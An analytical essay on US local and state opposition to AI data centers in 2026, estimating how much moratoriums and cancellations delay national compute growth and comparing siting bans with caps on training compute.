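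However, the elections may have made politicians less afraid of the industry. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars with little success. But the results reflected more than voters' views on data centers. Ruddock notes that statewide victories seldom depend on a single issue, and in an October Quinnipiac poll, only 2% of likely New York voters named AI data centers as the most important issue in the governor's race. Another 41% named the economy or the cost of living, although data centers may contribute to both concerns.

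### Local refusals and a national limit

Someone who votes against a data center may be happy to see it built in another state. Rep. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, supported a pause in her own state while most of her party opposed moratoriums. Delegate Joe Funkhouser opposed West Virginia's HB 2014 but wanted data centers to come. For both, the issue was who should decide and on what terms.

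The gap depends partly on what people object to. Noise, traffic and lost farmland affect a few square miles, and moving the project solves the problem for the people who complained. Water shortages can affect a whole river basin. Electricity bills can rise across a whole grid, even in a town that refused the data center. Residents of that town therefore have a reason to support a statewide pause, which helps explain why Hochul and Abbott both emphasized the grid.

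But a state can deal with higher bills by making data centers pay their own costs, so higher bills are not a good reason for a permanent limit. Hochul wants developers to bring their own power or pay extra for it, and she describes New York as "pro-technology". Luke Metzger, who runs the advocacy group Environment Texas, wanted the legislature to protect water, air and neighborhoods, but also said AI "has real promise". If developers met such demands, many of their opponents would have no reason to support a pause.

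Quiet fans, recycled water and on-site power would not satisfy people who want to limit AI itself, because a data center in Texas with all three could train the same model as a noisy one in Virginia. These opponents need a limit that applies wherever the computing power is located, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is the only one of these measures that attempts it. A farmer worried about the aquifer and a retiree kept awake by diesel generators may join them in opposing a building at a rezoning hearing, but neither needs Congress to stop data centers from being built elsewhere.

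The argument for local control can also be used against a national moratorium. A federal pause would overrule towns like Jay that want a data center, just as federal preemption would overrule towns that oppose one. Even the Barrett bill, H.R. 10119, which would protect counties' authority over siting, would not require them to reject data centers. A politician who campaigned on giving residents the final say would have to explain why residents who want a data center should be overruled.

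## Whether local refusals slow national compute growth

A national moratorium is very unlikely before 2029, so for now only local refusals and state pauses could limit how much compute the United States builds. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports more than 300 local moratoriums, and its data show 173 adopted in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025. Companies have still kept building. A rough calculation suggests that cancellations at the 2026 rate delay the growth of American compute by three weeks to four months.

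### How fast capacity is growing

In August 2026 Ben Cottier, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told Hoplamazian that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months since late 2024. He saw no clear acceleration after the federal orders but said growth might have slowed without them.

That record covers only one site at a time, so it is a poor guide to the country as a whole. Epoch AI calculated the record's doubling time from only ten data points, and allowing for errors in them gives a range of five to ten months. The record also rises in jumps. Epoch AI expected no data center to be much bigger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so a year without a new record would not mean that local opposition had started to work.

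Chip sales are a better guide to total capacity. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year, and Epoch AI sees weak evidence that it is still slowing.

Electricity use grows more slowly than compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, power capacity at the largest site doubles every ten months. The difference from compute's seven-month doubling time comes mostly from better hardware, since AI chips do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. S&P Global expected US data centers of every kind to need 82.3 gigawatts from utilities in 2026, 28% more than in 2025.

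| What is growing | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Compute at the largest AI data center | 7 months |
| AI compute sold worldwide each quarter | 9 months |
| Power capacity at the largest AI data center | 10 months |
| Utility power for all US data centers | About 34 months |

The nine-month figure suits the national question best. If sales keep doubling every nine months, total compute in use will eventually double about as fast.

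Growth could be even larger the next year. Davis and Olson cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of it already at an advanced stage of construction. In September 2025, the United States had roughly 17 gigawatts under construction, according to figures from Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF. Adding 50 gigawatts to S&P Global's 82 would be growth of about 60% in a year, so either construction is about to speed up or the two firms measure different things. At that pace, the 4 gigawatts that federal land might host by 2030 would equal about one month of construction.

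These figures don't yet show much about the effects of the 2026 refusals. The largest AI data centers take almost two years to go from empty land to operation, and others take longer. Most of the data centers that opened in 2026 got their local approvals before the opposition grew.

### How long refusals delay a given level of compute

Suppose capacity doubles every T months and refusals remove a share s of it. The country is left with 1 − s of the capacity it would have had, so that capacity has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to catch up. The time this takes is the delay:

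delay in months = T × log₂(1/(1 − s))

If refusals removed half of all capacity, for example, the rest would have to double once to catch up, which takes T months.

| Share of capacity lost | Delay if T = 7 months | Delay if T = 9 months | Delay if T = 34 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 months | 0.7 months | 2.5 months |
| 10% | 1.1 months | 1.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 25% | 2.9 months | 3.7 months | 14 months |
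| 50% | 7 months | 9 months | 34 months |

Fast growth makes refusals less effective, because the industry soon replaces whatever it loses. The formula depends on three assumptions:

- The share s counts only capacity that nobody builds elsewhere.
- The share stays the same from year to year.
- Refusals affect all capacity, including data centers that already exist.

The third assumption overstates the delay at first, because refusals don't close existing data centers. If capacity would otherwise double in nine months, and refusals blocked a quarter of new capacity starting today, the doubling would come about two months late, not 3.7. The delay would approach 3.7 months only after several more doublings.

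The second assumption matters more. Losing a constant share delays capacity by a fixed number of months without changing the growth rate, but losing a rising share slows growth. If the share lost went from 10% to 18%, then 25%, then 32% in successive years, the doubling time would lengthen from nine months to ten, and each doubling would add another month to the delay. After five years at that rate, capacity would be 64 times today's level instead of about 100 times.

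To keep that up, though, opponents would have to stop more than 40% of new capacity by the fifth year. If capacity doubled every 12 months, reaching 32 times today's level after five years, they would have to stop far more than that.

### From dollars to gigawatts

Data Center Watch and Relae value stopped projects in dollars, so comparing them with national growth requires a cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses $38 billion for each gigawatt of *IT power*, the power the servers themselves use. Of this, $26 billion pays for the servers, their chips and the network connecting them. The other $12 billion pays for land, buildings and utility work.

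Announced project values seem mostly to exclude the cost of chips. The projects Heatmap counted as canceled in early 2026 were worth $41.7 billion and would have used 3.5 gigawatts, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. Project Jarvis in Florida has a similar value per gigawatt.

| Projects | Value | Gigawatts if the value leaves out chips | Gigawatts if it includes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or delayed, January to March 2026 (Data Center Watch) | $130 billion | 10.8 | 3.4 |
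| Blocked or delayed, April to June 2026 (Data Center Watch) | $68 billion | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Canceled, July to September 2026 (Relae) | $64 billion | 5.3 | 1.7 |

Even the higher figures are not a measure of lost compute. A rough estimate of the real loss might go like this:

1. Heatmap's 3.5 gigawatts for the first quarter and 5.3 gigawatts for Relae's third quarter average 4.4 gigawatts a quarter, or about 18 gigawatts a year.
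2. Perhaps a third of those projects would otherwise have opened, which leaves 6 gigawatts.
3. Perhaps developers build half of that somewhere else, which leaves 3 gigawatts.
4. If the country adds 50 gigawatts in a year despite these losses, it has lost about 6% of what it would have added.

With a nine-month doubling time, a 6% loss costs a little over three weeks.

The second and third steps are guesses, but some evidence supports discounting heavily. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found that nearly all the projects opponents had stopped had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. They also judged that 311 of the 410 gigawatts of large requests to connect to the Texas grid as of April 2026 were phantom data center demand. On displacement, Tract proposed a similar project near its abandoned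 Arizona site within three months, while the Digital Gateway in Virginia has no obvious replacement.

Without either discount, the country would lose all 18 gigawatts, or 26% of what it would have added, a delay of about four months. The estimate also depends on the 50-gigawatt forecast. If only the half of that capacity at an advanced stage opened, a loss of 3 gigawatts would be about 11%, and the delay would be a month and a half.

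Delayed projects also add to the shortfall. If about 3 gigawatts of viable projects were running six months late at any time, the shortfall would temporarily double to 6 gigawatts. But many of the canceled projects would have opened in 2028 or later, when annual additions may be larger and the 3 gigawatts of canceled capacity would be a smaller share of them.

A developer can also move abroad. Epoch AI projects that a data center for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates will have the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, by the start of 2028. No data center had that much in late 2026. If a refusal in Ohio sends a project to the Gulf, the company still gets its computing power, but the project doesn't add to the US total.

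### Grid connections, turbines, chips and money

A local refusal reduces national compute only if approved sites are scarcer than everything else a data center needs, and at present they don't seem to be. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe an oversupply of early-stage projects, with more than a terawatt of large requests waiting for grid connections nationwide. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that data centers "can be almost anywhere", according to Hoplamazian.

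Connecting a project to the grid can take as long as six or seven years, and a developer that wants to generate its own power may wait years for turbines. A county that refuses a campus with no power supply is therefore not blocking compute that would have come online soon. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. If so, the supply of approved land matters somewhat more to compute growth, but chip supply is still a constraint too.

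Demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply, according to Epoch AI. If a company has a fixed number of chips and more sites than it can fill, a local refusal loses it only the money it spent on the application, because it can install the chips at another site. Local refusals start to reduce compute only when chips sit unused because there is nowhere to run them.

Financing is getting tighter but is still available. Fortune (2026) cites a Moody's forecast that the six largest builders will spend about $785 billion in 2026 and almost $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, which would make them more dependent on lenders. But in August, after studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

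Some analysts give local opposition a much bigger role. Fortune reports that Morgan Stanley sees the main constraint as an accumulation of local decisions "that federal policy cannot reach". Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) called local opposition the one thing that could slow the boom and said it arguably already had.

SemiAnalysis's own forecasts, however, are good evidence that local opposition did not slow construction in 2026. In the six months to June 2026, its estimate of the capacity that the largest technology companies would build for themselves by the end of the year changed by only about 1%. Its estimate for data centers that they and others rent changed by less than 5%. The forecasts are weaker evidence about 2028, because they were made before New York and Texas paused approvals, and projects due to open within months already had theirs.

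Morgan Stanley could therefore be right about the future even if SemiAnalysis is right about the present. Companies can order more turbines and chip factories can expand, but paying suppliers more does not make a county board more willing to approve a data center. Offering more to the local government may, as it did in Saline Township.

### When refusals would matter more

Local refusals might slow national compute growth if several large states acted at once, but moratoriums so far have mostly covered places where little was planned. Maine had less than 5 megawatts in the pipeline when its governor vetoed a statewide pause, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found no advanced projects in four Indiana counties that had adopted moratoriums. New York's pause has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt, according to Davis and Olson. That is about 2% of a year's growth at 50 gigawatts a year.

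Restrictions in Texas would matter far more than in most states, because it has 15 of the 99 large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks worldwide. Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. If those five states permanently stopped all new AI data centers and companies built none of them elsewhere, the loss might approach 37% of new capacity and eventually delay compute growth by about six months. A one-year pause would cause a shorter delay, because building would resume.

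Such coordination would be hard to achieve. GlobeSt, a real estate news outlet, reports that opposition has organized in 49 states but that statewide moratorium proposals have failed in six of them, including Maryland, Minnesota and Wisconsin. A state that expects its neighbors to pause also has more reason to stay open, since it could attract the investment they turn away.

**Losing the largest campuses**

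Few sites can supply more than a gigawatt of power to one campus. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that the five biggest campuses it tracks will each have 1.5 to 2.3 gigawatts of IT power when complete. One of these campuses has already run into serious trouble.

Project Jupiter is a $165 billion campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that Oracle plans to operate for OpenAI. The developers originally planned two separate gas power plants and requested a limit for each of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, because a plant counts as a major source at 250 tons. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The regulators received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision by three months.

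Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit much less. But the fuel cells needed a new gas pipeline, and the state's land office had refused to let it cross state land. In May, federal regulators began a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029.

Local opposition slowed every step of Project Jupiter, but the decisive obstacles came from state and federal agencies and from the lack of a pipeline. The project is a good example of how opponents can delay a well-funded campus without a county veto. Knuhtsen and colleagues think opposition rarely kills such projects outright.

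The delay is small relative to national compute growth but large for OpenAI. Epoch AI expects the campus to have 1.75 gigawatts of IT power, about two weeks of national growth by the same formula. OpenAI's entire data center capacity in 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, so it may be able to move its work elsewhere, but probably not without disrupting its plans.

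A company could also train one model across several smaller campuses. In October 2025, Epoch AI outlined how a 10-gigawatt training run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it thought developers would prefer to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. If local boards refused all the largest campuses, companies could train models this way instead, but training would be more awkward and expensive.

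Lenders may charge more interest if they expect local fights to delay projects. One extra percentage point on a $38 billion campus would cost $380 million a year, or 1% of the price, which builders could absorb. A long delay after the chips arrive would cost much more. If $26 billion of servers and networking equipment lost a fifth of its value each year, a year in storage would cost $5.2 billion. By September, Oracle had taken steps to protect itself from the cost of delays at Project Jupiter, which suggests this risk is beginning to affect contracts.

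### The debate among people worried about AI

Andy Masley, a writer known for rebutting claims about AI's environmental harm, is also worried about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He thinks the backlash against data centers is neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety, though he stresses his uncertainty. His main practical argument is that a company blocked in one county will find another, because data centers for training AI mostly need power and empty land. He thinks only a national moratorium with strong export controls would slow AI much.

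Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by five to ten hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. By the formula, a ten-hour delay corresponds to losing about 0.1% of compute. That loss may be a reasonable estimate for a state with few data centers, but it looks far too low for Texas. A permanent loss of 15% of new capacity would eventually delay compute by about two months, so even a one-year ban there could delay compute by weeks. The delay to AI progress, which is what Narayanan was estimating, should be shorter because progress also depends on better algorithms.

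Masley also argues that refusals hurt the wrong activity. Companies train the most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knew of no local block that had affected one of them. A general shortage of data centers would therefore make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the models kept improving.

The numbers mostly support him. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, only about 6% of the roughly 30 gigawatts at AI data centers worldwide at the end of that year. A leading AI company could respond to a 10% shortage by outbidding other users. But training and everyday use are not fully separate, because companies pay for training partly with money from customers. Project Jupiter also shows that opponents can at least delay one of the largest campuses.

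Masley's political worry is harder to test. He fears voters will see a ban on data centers as the toughest position on AI, so politicians will get credit for supporting a ban without regulating the models themselves. Most people who oppose data centers give reasons other than AI safety, and he thinks exaggerated claims about water and energy make people less willing to believe that AI is powerful. But a legislator who has fought a data center may be easier to interest in an AI bill than one who has never thought about AI.

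Local fights are probably more useful for getting information than for limiting compute growth. Training frontier models requires large buildings that are hard to hide and need many permits. A state or utility could refuse to connect a campus until its developer disclosed whether the campus would train advanced models, who would use it, and how to shut it down in an emergency. Adding questions about training to an audit like Governor Abbott's in Texas would be a small change, although companies would probably resist answering them.

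Advocates of a national pause can pursue local and federal action together. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends a federal halt until public protections are in place and would let states and towns adopt stricter rules of their own, so local refusals would add to a national limit rather than replace it.

### A siting ban and a limit on compute

A siting ban controls where companies can build, while a compute limit would control how many chips they can use or how much computation they can put into training a model.

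Some Ohio cities have banned data centers above 25 megawatts. If all its power went to servers, a data center at that limit could hold the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s at the ratio of computing to power in Amazon's New Carlisle data center, or 30,000 at the ratio in Colossus 2. With chip energy efficiency rising 40% a year, the same 25 megawatts would support about twice as much compute two years later.

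A nationwide construction ban, including the one that Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, would greatly slow compute growth but would not freeze AI development. Companies could keep replacing old chips in existing buildings, unless the law treated that as an expansion. If they replaced them fast enough to keep up with efficiency gains, compute would still double about every two years, rather than every nine months.

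If Congress capped the total calculations a company could use to train one model, the cap would apply wherever the computers were, so the company could not avoid it by splitting the work among a dozen small data centers. The law could also exempt a hospital's servers and the computers that answer ordinary users' questions. That would address Masley's complaint that siting bans mostly restrict the use of AI.

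Enforcement would be harder than checking for construction, because officials would need to know who owned the chips and how the owners used them. Epoch AI can already estimate chip sales from company reports and customs records, so a government that can demand sales records could probably do better. Verifying how a company used its chips would be harder, and a limit that applied only in the United States would still let companies train models abroad.

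A cap would also need regular revision, because a raw count of computation misses some improvements in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap. A cap would not protect people who live next to the generators, so a country that adopted one would still need local zoning.
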